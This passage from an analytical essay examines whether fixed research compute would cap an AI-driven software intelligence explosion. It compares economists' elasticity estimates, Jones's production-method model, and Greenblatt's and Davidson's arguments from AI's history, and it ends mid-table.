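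The studies above support his figure of two. In the data that Growiec and colleagues used, research capital grew by 3.4% a year and research labour by 2.1%, so capital per researcher rose about 1.9-fold in 51 years. The variation behind Oberfield and Raval's estimate is probably even smaller. Even if wages were 50% higher in one zone than in another, a plant elasticity of 0.4 would imply only 18% more machinery per worker.

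Such data can reveal little about a ceiling. A simple calculation shows this by comparing elasticities of 0.7 and 1, again with fixed compute and a compute weight of one half.

| Cognitive labour, compared with today | Speed if σ = 0.7 | Speed if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.0 | 316 |

The two predictions differ by less than 3% when labour doubles, but by a factor of more than sixty when it is multiplied by a hundred thousand. Economists can still tell the two elasticities apart in ordinary data, because they look at how firms respond to prices as well as how much they produce. But this only gives them the elasticity near the current mix of inputs.

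Davidson noted that nobody has tested the CES function over such a large range, and that economists use it mainly because it is mathematically convenient. Oberfield and Raval defined the manufacturing sector's elasticity as the response to a small change in prices, without assuming a CES function or any other particular production function for the sector. The ceiling of 5.0 comes from putting their number into a CES function and extending it far beyond their data, so it isn't their result.

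Extrapolation makes the ceiling more uncertain in both directions, so this objection doesn't show that the real ceiling is higher. The elasticity could fall as labour becomes more abundant. Once researchers have designed every experiment as well as possible, more thinking might add almost nothing, and progress would level off sooner than the CES function predicts. The elasticity could also rise if researchers found ways of working that needed fewer experiments. Davidson therefore needs other arguments for his view that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0.

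Some of those arguments are about how AI research differs from manufacturing. Davidson argued that a washing machine factory has no clear equivalent of testing an idea on a smaller model first. He also expected optimising every part of the process to bring much larger gains in AI research than in a factory. Factory estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones, and many cover too short a time for firms to reorganise. These are good reasons to think the elasticity in AI research could be different, but they don't provide a value for it.

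Erdil and Barnett admitted that their evidence was weak, but argued that people should still start from the cases where data exist and be cautious about predicting an explosion. This seems a reasonable starting point. Knoblach and colleagues found that elasticities in most industries don't differ significantly from that of the whole economy, and the estimate for research is in the same range. Someone who knew nothing else about AI research should probably guess that its elasticity is below 1.

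But that guess isn't precise enough to support the claim that progress would fizzle out within an order of magnitude. In the earlier calculation, a company has unlimited labour from the first day and r is 1.4. With the range from Knoblach and colleagues, software would improve by between 2.2-fold and about 650-fold before growth fell back to today's rate. If the compute weight is two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for AI laboratories, the top of the range drops to about 44-fold, still well over an order of magnitude.

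## Short-run and long-run substitution

How well a firm can replace one input with another depends partly on how long it has to adjust. If a restaurant doubles its cooks overnight but keeps the same ovens, it won't serve many more meals tomorrow. Within a few months, the owner could switch to dishes that need more chopping and less baking, and the extra cooks would become useful. *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2019) defines the short run as the case where a firm still uses the production method it had before conditions changed, and the long run as the case where it has finished moving to the method that best suits the new conditions.

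Davidson used this distinction in his Forethought note, arguing that most economists' estimates of the elasticity describe short periods, such as the effect of extra labour on next year's output, and that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. Fast-thinking AI workers might complete the whole adjustment "in days or weeks", so the long-run elasticity would apply. He thought it could be close to 1, the value at which the ceiling on research speed disappears. He took his reason from Charles Jones, the economist whose 1995 growth model underlies the equation for software progress.

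### Production methods as ideas

Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, tried to reconcile the history of American growth with estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Income per person had grown at a roughly steady rate for 125 years, while computers and other equipment kept getting cheaper relative to other goods. According to a standard theorem, an economy can grow steadily with capital keeping a constant share of income only if the production function is Cobb–Douglas, which has an elasticity of 1, or if all technical progress works by making labour more productive. Cheaper equipment looks like progress in capital, which suggests that the production function is Cobb–Douglas. But most studies had found elasticities below 1. Jones proposed that the elasticity is low in the short run and equal to 1 in the long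 run.

He treats each production method as an idea that works well for one particular mix of inputs. In the simplest version, a method needs its inputs in fixed proportions and produces

min(b · K, c · L)

where b is the output that one unit of capital can support and c is the output that one unit of labour can support. The smaller of the two products sets the output, so extra labour achieves nothing once capital runs short. For an AI laboratory, K is research compute and L is cognitive labour.

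Suppose a laboratory knows one research method, with output min(K, L), where K is compute and L is labour. With one unit of each it produces 1, and if its labour grows to 100 it still produces 1. Now suppose it learns a second method, min(10K, 0.1L), which gets ten times as much research out of each unit of compute but a tenth as much out of each unit of labour. With K = 1 and L = 100, the second method produces 10. A Cobb–Douglas function with a compute weight of one half also gives √(1 × 100) = 10. Neither method allows any substitution between compute and labour, but switching from the first to the second raises output as much as an elasticity of 1 would.

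The two methods match Cobb–Douglas poorly in between. With ten units of labour, either method alone produces 1 and splitting the compute between them produces 1.8, compared with 3.2 under Cobb–Douglas. Adding more methods narrows the gap. If there is a method with c = 1/b for every value of b, the laboratory can pick the one that uses both inputs fully, where b · K = L/b. This gives b = √(L/K) and an output of √(K · L), which is exactly Cobb–Douglas.

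| Cognitive labour, with K = 1 | First method only | Better of the two methods | Every method up to b = 10 | Every method, no limit on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Once a laboratory has no more methods to switch to, its output has a ceiling again. Each method can produce at most b · K, so if the highest b is 10, a laboratory with one unit of compute can never produce more than 10.

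The CES ceilings in the earlier sections can arise in the same way. Suppose the available methods satisfy b^0.4 + c^0.4 = 2 instead of c = 1/b. Then even a laboratory that uses labour so wastefully that c is close to zero can raise b only to 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Choosing the best method for each mix of inputs gives exactly the CES function with a compute weight of one half and ρ = −0.4, which has the same ceiling. (To check this, set b = F/K and c = F/L and solve for F.) So a dispute about ρ can also be a dispute about whether there is a limit to how much research a laboratory can get out of one unit of compute by thinking harder.

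### The assumption behind an elasticity of 1

A list of methods with exactly the right shape would be a strange coincidence, so Jones looked for a process of discovery that could produce one. In his model, each new method comes with a random b and a random c. The two are independent, and each follows a Pareto distribution:

P(b > x) = (b₀/x)^β and P(c > x) = (c₀/x)^α

where b₀ and c₀ are the lowest possible values. A larger β makes methods that save a lot of capital rarer, and a larger α does the same for methods that save labour.

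Jones explains the Pareto distribution by comparing heights with incomes. If the tallest person in a sample is 6 feet 6 inches and someone taller turns up, the newcomer probably won't be more than 5% taller, and the chance of a margin that large falls as the record rises. With incomes, that chance stays about the same however high the record is. Jones assumes that ideas are like incomes in this respect.

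Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, the working paper for an article published in 2005, shows that after N attempts at discovery the best available method produces, on average, an amount proportional to

(N · K^β · L^α)^(1/(α + β))

This is a Cobb–Douglas function in which the weight on capital is β/(α + β). In a simulation with α = 5, β = 2.5 and about 500 methods per round, the predicted weight was one third and Jones measured 0.325. The individual methods in that simulation had an elasticity of only 0.5.

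There is some evidence for the Pareto assumption. Jones cites a study of German and American patents in which a Pareto distribution accurately described the values of patents worth more than $500,000 or 100,000 Deutsche Marks, although a lognormal distribution fitted the full range better. He also cites a proof by Samuel Kortum that models of this type produce steady exponential growth only if the best ideas follow a Pareto distribution.

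But *A new class of production functions*, which takes Jones's model as its benchmark, finds that changing his assumptions "even very slightly" overturns this result. One such change is to let b and c be correlated. León-Ledesma and Satchi replace random discovery with a smooth menu of methods and find that the long-run elasticity is always higher than the short-run one. It equals 1 only if the menu forms a straight line when b and c are plotted on logarithmic scales. They also mention a result by Jakub Growiec, who co-wrote the study of research capital in the previous section. If b and c follow Weibull distributions, which make extreme values rarer, the long-run function can be CES, and this can bring back the ceiling.

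Even under Jones's assumptions, the Cobb–Douglas pattern holds only within the range of methods already discovered. In each round, his simulation used input mixes between those of the most and least capital-intensive methods. Beyond that range, no discovered method suits the extra labour. The highest b among N discovered methods typically grows in proportion to N^(1/β), so raising it tenfold takes 10^β times as many methods, or about 316 times as many at β = 2.5.

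### What long-run estimates show

Davidson's claim that longer-run estimates are higher has good support. In *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, Chirinko and Mallick (2014) compared changes in each American industry's ratio of capital to output with changes in the relative price of capital. They used a statistical filter to keep only movements that take eight years or more to complete a cycle, and estimated an elasticity of about 0.41. When they included faster fluctuations, down to two-year cycles, the estimate fell to between 0.12 and 0.24.

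However, their long-run elasticity is still far below 1. With a compute weight of one half, using it instead of their short-run elasticity would raise the ceiling only from 1.1–1.2 times today's speed to about 1.6 times. When they let the elasticity differ between industries, the combined figure was higher but still well below 1. Knoblach and colleagues' range of 0.45 to 0.87 is also for the long run.

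Some long-run estimates are above 1. In 2014, Karabarbounis and Neiman used long-term trends across countries to estimate a value of about 1.3, which would remove the ceiling. But Gechert and colleagues cite later work that attributes this high figure to biases.

Davidson is only partly right that the literature is mostly short-run. Gechert and colleagues found that about 70% of published estimates were meant to describe the long run but did nothing specific to isolate it. Short-run fluctuations may have lowered some of these estimates. The 0.7 estimate that Erdil and Barnett used comes from Oberfield and Raval, who compared places whose wages had differed for decades, so it is less open to this criticism.

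A better defence of Davidson's view is that even these long-run studies mostly capture firms choosing among existing methods. A factory facing 10% higher wages can buy a more automated machine already on the market. Neither the factory nor anyone else has had much reason to invent a way of working with a thousand times as many people per machine. The estimates therefore don't show how far invention could go if an input became that abundant, and they give no particular reason to expect an elasticity of exactly 1.

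### Stable income shares and their rival explanation

Davidson also pointed out that Cobb–Douglas is a good model of long-run growth. Economists like it partly because it keeps capital's share of income constant however much capital accumulates. In the American figures Jones collected, capital's share was fairly stable, at 31% in 1960 and 34% in 1996.

The pattern is much weaker in individual industries and in other countries. Over the same period, capital's share rose from 13% to 46% in the American leather industry and fell from 41% to 22% in motor vehicles. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, it rose from about 32% to 40% between the early 1980s and the end of the 1990s. Jones called the conventional belief in constant shares "misguided". His model allows for these swings because firms can be stuck with an old production method for a while.

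Labour-augmenting technical change, which has the same effect as adding workers, could also explain stable shares, even if the elasticity is below 1. Suppose capital per worker grows tenfold. If capital and labour are complements and technology doesn't change, capital's share falls, because the return on each machine falls more than tenfold relative to wages. But if new technology also lets each worker do the work of ten, the ratio of machines to effective workers stays the same, and so do the shares, whatever the elasticity.

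In his 2003 paper, Jones gave two reasons to doubt this explanation. Falling equipment prices suggest that technology has improved capital as well as labour, and theories in which progress ends up purely labour-augmenting depend on very specific assumptions. León-Ledesma and Satchi also find the explanation hard to justify. But in Jones's later paper, both explanations hold. The Pareto assumption makes the overall function Cobb–Douglas and also means that over time the methods in use improve only in output per worker. Researchers keep discovering methods with a higher b, but as capital accumulates, firms do better by choosing ones with a higher c.

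If the long-run elasticity really is 1, abundant labour can gradually replace compute in AI research. If labour-augmenting progress kept income shares stable, the historical record only shows that technology made labour go further while machines became plentiful. A laboratory with millions of AI workers and a fixed stock of chips would instead need technology that made compute go further. It would have a strong incentive to look for such technology, but a century of stable income shares is little evidence of how easy it would be to find.

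### How fast a laboratory could reorganise

Davidson is probably right that AI laboratories could adjust faster than factories. Jones describes a family of models in which a firm chooses its ratio of workers to machines when it builds a machine and can't change it afterwards, so the firm's overall ratio changes only as it replaces its equipment. Chips are much more flexible. A company can use the same cluster for one large experiment today and a thousand small ones tomorrow, and it can give a million AI workers new instructions without retraining or relocating anyone.

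But adjusting quickly doesn't raise the long-run elasticity. If the long-run value is 0.41, a laboratory that reorganises in a week just reaches a ceiling of 1.6 sooner. Davidson's argument needs both fast adjustment and an elasticity close to 1. He took the argument only as a reason to treat values of ρ near zero as seriously as the published estimates, not as proof that ρ is zero.

AI workers could compare known ways of organising research mostly by thinking, but they would have to test a new method. Suppose they believe they can predict how a large model will behave from a much smaller experiment than researchers use now. To check this, they would have to train some larger models, which uses scarce compute and takes time however fast the workers think.

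The need for large test runs matters little if a few of them can establish a method that then saves compute in thousands of later experiments. If researchers have to check the method again for every new kind of model, compute continues to limit the search.

Jones's model can illustrate the second case, assuming labour is so abundant that only the highest b matters. Neither Jones nor Davidson made this calculation. If each new method takes a fixed amount of compute to discover, the number of methods, N, grows steadily and the ceiling rises in proportion to N^(1/β). At β = 2.5, doubling N raises the ceiling by only 32%.

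The search goes faster if each improvement in b also reduces the compute needed to test further methods. With β still at 2.5, the ceiling then rises by about 59% each time total search time doubles, so its percentage growth rate still falls over time. If β is 1, the ceiling grows exponentially, and if β is below 1, it grows faster than exponentially, even though every test uses compute.

So a need for experiments would slow the reorganisation but not necessarily stop it. Jones notes that studies of patent values and scientific productivity typically find Pareto parameters between 0.5 and 1.5. He used higher values because low ones imply that each record-breaking idea is a very large improvement on the last. None of these estimates is for methods of AI research, so the question remains open. Based on them, "days or weeks" seems a reasonable guess for adopting known methods but an optimistic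 one for inventing the methods that a much larger workforce would need.

### Whether one open route is enough

Davidson's last argument, which he considered among his most important, is that the CES function with ρ below zero is the wrong model for AI research. It describes a "weakest link" process, in which one scarce input holds everything back. He suggested that AI research might be closer to a "strongest link" process, in which only one of several routes to better AI has to work. Laboratories might learn from small experiments, design better experiments, build better tools around existing models, or use models to produce training data for their successors. Each route would have its own ρ, and laboratories would move to whichever made the best use of abundant labour.

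This is similar to Jones's idea of choosing among methods, and the mathematics partly supports it. Suppose a laboratory's main route has a compute weight of one half and ρ = −0.4, so its ceiling is 5.7. A second route is a tenth as productive today but has ρ = 0 and therefore no ceiling. The table compares the two routes with compute held fixed.

| Cognitive labour, compared with today | Speed on the main route | Speed on the second route |
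|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 1 |
| 2,600 times | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 32 |

The second route looks unimportant today, and a study of current research would probably miss it, but it eventually removes the ceiling. Until labour has grown about 2,600-fold, though, it doesn't help, and progress is limited to about five times today's speed. This reverses Davidson's overall picture, in which compute matters little early in a software intelligence explosion and a lot later. For early progress to be fast, the second route would have to be nearly as productive as the main one from the beginning.

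The argument has two other problems. First, the routes may share a bottleneck, because a laboratory has to run models to find out whether a new tool or a new batch of training data improves them. Some tests need much less compute than others, but listing more routes adds little to the argument if they all depend on the same kind of compute-intensive test. Second, a single route may run out of ideas sooner than the whole field would. The estimates of r, the returns to software research, come from progress on many fronts at once. If laboratories had to rely on one route, r could be lower, and progress could slow even without a ceiling.

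Davidson's argument is still a good reason not to treat ρ as a fixed property of AI research. Even if the elasticity of substitution measured on today's main route to AI progress is low, it could be higher for the field as a whole. To show that compute stops the acceleration, a sceptic has to argue that it limits every route that matters, which Erdil and Barnett's factory data can't establish.

The most extreme case of substitution is a thought experiment that Davidson tentatively credited to Ryan Greenblatt. A laboratory with unlimited AI workers could have them do the arithmetic of training a neural network in their heads. Thinking would then replace compute completely, so ρ can't be negative in the limit. Davidson acknowledged that this wouldn't be feasible in practice.

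The example shows that the ceiling isn't a logical necessity, but it has no practical bearing on a company with a fixed number of chips, because the company's AI workers run on those chips too. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each word or word fragment it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need at least 200 billion operations to write out the result of one multiplication, which a chip can do directly in a single operation. A company that wanted more experiments would do far better to shut down some of its AI workers and run the experiments on their chips.

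## Whether a low ceiling fits the history of AI research

Data on factories cover only small changes in the mix of inputs, but the mix in AI research has changed enormously. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, based an objection on this history in a comment on Davidson's Forethought note. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current AI boom, while the number of people working on leading AI systems had grown by only three or perhaps four. He argued that if compute and researchers were strong complements, one of them should have become nearly worthless over that period, and neither has.

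### A hundred thousand times more compute per researcher

If labour grew by three orders of magnitude, compute per researcher grew 100,000-fold. In the CES function, the two inputs' shares of the marginal gain are related by

labour's share / compute's share = [(1 − a)/a] · (L/K)^ρ

At ρ = −0.4, a 100,000-fold fall in L/K multiplies this ratio by 100. What follows depends on when the two inputs mattered equally.

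If compute and labour matter equally today, as Davidson assumed, then at ρ = −0.4 labour's share in 2012 was only 1%, and unlimited researchers would have sped up AI research by just 2.5%. If the two mattered equally in 2012 instead, compute's share has fallen to 1% by now. Unlimited AI labour could then speed up research about 100,000-fold without any new chips, which would defeat the compute objection. A sceptic who accepts ρ = −0.4 therefore has to place the point of equal importance fairly close to the present and accept that extra researchers were almost useless in 2012.

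The table shows what other values of ρ imply about 2012 if the inputs matter equally today.

| ρ | Labour's share in 2012 | Highest speed with unlimited researchers, compared with actual speed in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.001% | 1.00001 |
| −0.4 | 1% | 1.03 |
| −0.2 | 9% | 1.6 |
| −0.1 | 24% | 16 |
| 0 | 50% | no ceiling |

Greenblatt doubted that extra labour would have been almost useless in AlexNet's day. He thought it would obviously have helped three or four years before he wrote, when companies had about a hundredth as much compute. If labour and compute mattered equally then and the workforce hadn't grown since, with ρ = −0.4 unlimited labour could now speed up research about 140-fold on existing chips.

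He also thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if compute and labour were in balance now, because compute has grown so much faster. This part of his argument is weaker. At ρ = −0.4, both shares stay above 10% while compute per researcher grows about 60,000-fold, which took more than 12 years at the average pace, so a balance at some point in that period isn't surprising. The sceptic's problem is what the formula implies about the start of that period.

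The history of AI research is more relevant to a software intelligence explosion than any factory data. If research labour grew 100,000-fold while the number of chips stayed fixed, compute per researcher would fall to roughly its 2012 level, a ratio the field has already worked with. Davidson complained that nobody had tested the CES function over such a range. This history is a rough test, and a low ρ fits it poorly, at least if a given amount of compute was as useful to a researcher in 2012 as it is now.

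### A slow researcher, an abacus and a company of aliens

In the first of three thought experiments Greenblatt added, the only person working on AI is Bob, who has all of today's compute. He is as able as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times slower. People in Bob's world could use ρ = −0.4 to argue that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about fourfold (the formula gives 5.7 with a compute weight of one half). They would be badly wrong, because real AI companies are far more than four times faster than Bob. Greenblatt argued that a ceiling is meaningless without an assumption about how scarce each input is at the start.

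Davidson replied that he had made such an assumption and that it doesn't hold in Bob's world. Companies there would pay almost nothing for more chips, because Bob can't use the ones he has. The compute weight would therefore be tiny and the ceiling very high. He is right on the arithmetic. If a real company has a thousand researchers, and labour and compute matter equally to its output, Bob's labour is a ten-thousandth of the company's. At ρ = −0.4, the compute weight in his world is about 2.5% and the ceiling is about 10,600 times his speed. The real company, at about 1,900 times his speed, is well below that ceiling.

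The second thought experiment keeps today's staff but replaces their chips with a man using an abacus. Since the CES function treats both inputs alike, people in this world could argue that modern chips, some 10^16 times faster, would speed up progress only about fourfold. Davidson again answered that another researcher would add almost nothing there, so compute would clearly be the limit and equal weights would not be a sensible starting point.

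He argued that the real world is different because neither input is a hard limit. Companies pay top researchers very high salaries and researchers keep asking for more chips, so he reasoned that more of either must be worth a lot. Another participant objected that pay could overstate what labour adds to research, because a famous researcher's salary may partly reflect an ability to impress investors or the profit a company can make from a small lead over its rivals.

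Spending figures support Davidson on the main point. Whitfill cites a report in The Information that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If companies minimise their costs, labour's share is 41% and compute's is 59%. Counting most of OpenAI's reported training budget as experiments would raise compute's share to above 80%. Neither input's share is close to 1% in either case. But these figures only confirm that both inputs matter today, which is the assumption that makes researchers appear useless in 2012.

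The third thought experiment is harder to answer. It involves a company with OpenAI's resources, staffed by aliens whose brains work ten times slower than ours and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guessed that this company might be ten times slower than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff thought ten times faster than humans and were all as good as the best human researcher should be perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI, or more. It would be strange if the benefits of better researchers ran out at exactly the human level.

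The symmetry isn't guaranteed. At ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, cutting labour about 32-fold makes a company ten times slower, while raising it 32-fold makes the company only 3.2 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), give a similar example from farming: a hundredth of the water would ruin a wheat crop, but a hundred times as much would barely help it. They doubt that AI research is like this, because compute has varied so much since AlexNet without either labour or compute becoming the only input that mattered. They also point out that the aliens could reason about themselves as we do. Unless we know how close human researchers are to some absolute limit, we have no more reason than the aliens to think we've reached it.

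Davidson considered this probably the strongest of Greenblatt's arguments. A sceptic could reply that the aliens would have more compute than they could use, whereas human researchers plainly want more. The human level would then be special by coincidence, but we could check this by looking at how much researchers value chips. Davidson found this reply hard to believe, because the aliens could use extra compute to search automatically through network designs or run every experiment at a large scale. Evolution produced intelligence by trial and error with hardly any thinking. He concluded that a sceptic could still insist that extra compute would be useless to the aliens, but that this would make the sceptic's position less plausible.

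Greenblatt and Lifland's version of the slow-company comparison compares a normal company with one that has the same total compute but only a week to use it instead of a year, and 800 researchers instead of 4,000. A commenter on *Slow corporations* objected that the slow company would have 625,000 chips per researcher and methods designed for a completely different mix of chips and researchers. Historically, compute grew gradually and the field adapted. A world that had always had slow researchers would have put much more effort into automating its experiments. The record since 2012 is therefore evidence about long-run substitution, but it can't rule out a lower ceiling in the first weeks after a sudden influx of AI workers, before a laboratory has reorganised.

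### The falling price of compute

Another participant questioned using changes in the ratio of compute to researchers to estimate the elasticity. Compute has become vastly cheaper relative to researchers, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher unless they could use the two only in fixed proportions. Estimating the elasticity therefore requires the change in relative price as well as the change in the ratio. If compute became 100,000 times cheaper relative to researchers, a 100,000-fold rise in compute per researcher fits an elasticity of 1. If it became ten million times cheaper, the same rise fits an elasticity of about 0.71, or ρ = −0.4.

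This reply is correct, but the simple model still doesn't fit the history. If companies minimise costs, the model links the ratio of compute to labour to how they divide their budgets, so the test doesn't need the price history. At ρ = −0.4, a 100,000-fold rise in compute per researcher should come with a hundredfold fall in spending on compute relative to salaries. Given the OpenAI figures, this implies that a laboratory in 2012 would have spent about $140 on compute for every dollar of pay, but the three researchers behind AlexNet trained it on two gaming graphics cards. Greenblatt argued more generally that if the inputs were complements, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, and they seem to have done the opposite. Whitfill and Wu later used both prices and quantities to estimate the elasticity for four companies.

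A defender of low substitution can still change the model in at least two ways. The first is to adjust the inputs. If compute has strongly diminishing returns, so that useful experimental results grow only with its square root, eight orders of magnitude of compute count as four. Labour's share in 2012 is then 28% instead of 1%, even with ρ = −0.4. Growth in labour should also be discounted, because large teams duplicate work and later recruits may be less able. Greenblatt put effective labour growth at perhaps two orders of magnitude, which lowers the share to 14%. Better programming tools would raise the share again by making each researcher more productive.

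The second way is to drop the symmetry between the inputs. Greenblatt suggested a model in which more compute always speeds up research, while labour multiplies that speed only up to a fixed maximum. A company might, for example, reach a point where no amount of thought could improve the design of its experiments. He found this somewhat plausible, though it has the odd consequence that extra labour eventually becomes worthless even if compute grows too. Davidson found that less odd, but thought such a limit was unlikely to matter before research had become ten times faster. The historical record can't settle this, because human researchers may never have come close to the maximum.

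Davidson accepted Greenblatt's main argument as a strong objection to the simple CES model, and said that anyone using that model should put ρ above −0.2. This strengthened his existing view that ρ was probably between −0.2 and 0. The limit of −0.2 excludes most of the values economists have estimated, and raises the lowest acceptable ceiling from 5.7 to 32 if the compute weight is one half. Davidson didn't extend the argument to a model that counts experiments near the size of the largest training runs instead of raw compute, because the number of such experiments has changed much less.

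### Compute and software growing together

Epoch AI drew on the same history when it compared fields of software. Compute and software progress both grew fastest in AI, and at about the same rate, which would be an odd coincidence if experiments contributed nothing.

The match between the two rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI also gained money and talent over the same years, which could have driven both. Chan and colleagues point out that compute may also make an idea more valuable without helping anyone find it. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. Researchers who measure software progress while training runs are growing will credit some of that gain to the software. This source of measured progress would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed,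 however well AI workers designed their experiments. That is a reason for caution about an explosion, but a different problem from a shortage of experiments.

Equal growth rates also provide little evidence about substitution. Under Cobb–Douglas, which has no ceiling, faster growth in compute produces faster progress too. Recent data from companies don't distinguish the possibilities well either. The growth rates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* are equivalent to about 3.7-fold a year for research compute and 2.3-fold for labour. Compute per researcher therefore rises only about 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than in Greenblatt's estimate for the period since AlexNet.

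A better historical argument for the sceptics is that some ideas seemed to work only once researchers had enough compute. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode (2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel noted that many researchers were already trying to make language models reason in 2022 but succeeded only once they had far more chips. Greenblatt replied that reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning could probably have produced interesting results even with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, if someone had done it well. Plentiful compute helped partly because it let researchers succeed despite bugs and badly chosen settings.

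If he is right, researchers used compute in place of careful work, and could have used less of it by working more carefully. That supports the view that research effort can substitute for compute over at least part of the range. But his account of what would have happened with GPT-3 is a guess, and he agreed that experiments near the largest scale had been pretty important to past progress.

### Automation without an explosion

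Epoch AI also cited the fact that past automation of research work had brought no explosion, which suggests that the remaining tasks limit how fast research goes. But people still did those remaining tasks. If a researcher spends half her time writing code and a tool makes that part instantaneous, she works at most twice as fast, even with unlimited compute. An AI system that did the whole job would remove that limit, and only then would a shortage of experiments be easy to see.

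The record of AI progress has also changed since Epoch AI wrote. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress on three of four measures of AI ability from around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks where a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, from the evaluation group METR, reports that the length of task AI systems can handle has doubled about every three and a half months since 2024, compared with every seven months in METR's earlier estimate. That is roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold.

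Sceptics can therefore no longer cite a steady trend as evidence that automation makes no difference. But automation may not have caused the faster trend, because companies were also using more compute for reinforcement learning and for running their models. These measures also track what AI systems can do, not how much research a company gets out of a fixed number of chips.

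## What is scarce: compute, experiments, or experiments near the frontier

The calculations so far have treated research compute as the fixed input. But researchers need chips only to run experiments, and the compute each experiment requires can fall. Davidson argued in his Forethought note that the real bottleneck is the number of experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, as long as the models it tests stay equally capable. Both inputs then grow during a software intelligence explosion, so neither is fixed as the compute objection requires.

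Davidson anticipated the sceptical reply that progress depends on near-frontier experiments and that better software doesn't increase their number. These experiments each use a sizeable fraction, such as 1%, of the compute in the largest training run.

### Counting the same chips in three ways

Suppose a company uses 400 units of compute a year, 100 on its largest training run and 300 on experiments. A near-frontier experiment takes 1 unit, so the company can run 300 of them. Then its researchers find methods that make training ten times as efficient.

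If the company keeps testing models of the same ability as before, each experiment now takes a tenth of a unit, so it can run 3,000 a year. But it will probably use another 100 units on its next big training run and get a model that would have needed 1,000 units with the old methods. An experiment that uses 1% as much compute as that run still takes 1 unit, so the company can run only 300 a year.

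Whitfill and Wu write the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x · K_res / K_train

where K_res is research compute, K_train is the compute used for training, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate. If they can learn only from full-size runs, x is 1. If they can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. (In the example, x is 100.) Better software makes both K_res and K_train go further by the same factor, so it cancels out.

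The table shows how this affects research speed if AI labour also grows tenfold. It uses the CES function with a compute weight of one half and ρ = −0.4.

| What counts as the second input | Amount before | Amount after | Research speed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 300 units | 300 units | 2.4 |
| Experiments at a fixed level of ability | 300 | 3,000 | 10 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 300 | 300 | 2.4 |

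With fixed chips, the near-frontier version gives the same forecast as the raw-compute version. The two differ over the past, when chips and training runs were both growing. If the company in the example had ten times as many chips and divided them the same way, it would have ten times the research compute but still 300 near-frontier experiments.

### How complements could still allow an explosion

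Whitfill and Wu had concluded that if thinking and compute are complements, an explosion requires φ to be above 1, which they found implausible. In the discussion under the forum version of their paper, Davidson pointed out that their equation lets better software multiply AI workers but not experiments. If it multiplies both, the equation becomes

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(A · K_res, A · K_inf)^λ

where K_inf is the inference compute that runs the AI workers. Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output whatever the elasticity is. Research effort therefore grows in proportion to A, and growth is explosive if φ + λ is above 1, as in a model with no experiments at all.

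Another participant doubted that the two efficiencies would improve together. Experiments mostly involve training models, while AI workers are finished models that a company runs. A method that makes models cheaper to run might do little for the cost of training them. Davidson replied with separate equations for the efficiency of experiments, A_exp, and of cognitive labour, A_cog. With λ included and constants left out, they are

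dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp · F(A_exp · K_res, A_cog · K_inf)^λ

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog · F(A_exp · K_res, A_cog · K_inf)^λ

Whitfill worked out when the efficiency of AI labour would explode. If the inputs are complements, the one that improves more slowly holds back the other, so returns to research must be high enough in both areas, meaning that φ_exp + λ and φ_cog + λ are both above 1. (As before, φ_cog above 1 would also be enough.) If the inputs are substitutes, high returns in either area are enough. The elasticity therefore determines the outcome only when one kind of efficiency would explode and the other wouldn't. Whitfill said that this had changed his view, a substantial concession because his paper with Wu had treated the elasticity as central to whether an explosion is plausible.

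He also noted that the argument doesn't work for near-frontier experiments, where the efficiency gains cancel. To get around this, a company would have to keep training models of today's ability with less and less compute, and stop using the savings to train better ones. Davidson agreed, and thought a company could do this at least for a while. This would produce an explosion in the number of AI workers the company could run, but not in their capability. The company could later have those workers design a superintelligent system, or use its efficient methods in one very large training run.

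Under that plan, the company would go without smarter AI researchers in the meantime, and its methods might work well only on models of the frozen size.

### Between the two versions

As the frontier advances, useful experiments may have to get bigger, but not by as much as the largest run does. Suppose each 1% improvement in software raises the number of useful experiments by e percent. The near-frontier version sets e at 0, and Davidson's version sets it at 1. Nobody in the exchange made the following calculation, but it is a small extension of the earlier condition for acceleration, s · r > 1:

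r · [s + (1 − s) · e] > 1

As before, s is labour's share of the marginal gain. If the inputs are complements and e is below 1, labour still outgrows experiments and s falls towards 0. Acceleration can then last indefinitely only if e · r is above 1. The table shows how far software improves before acceleration ends, again with a compute weight of one half and ρ = −0.4.

| Growth in useful experiments for each 1% improvement in software (e) | r = 1.4 | r = 3 |
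|---|---|---|
| 0 | never accelerates | 5.7-fold |
| 0.25% | never accelerates | 1,024-fold |
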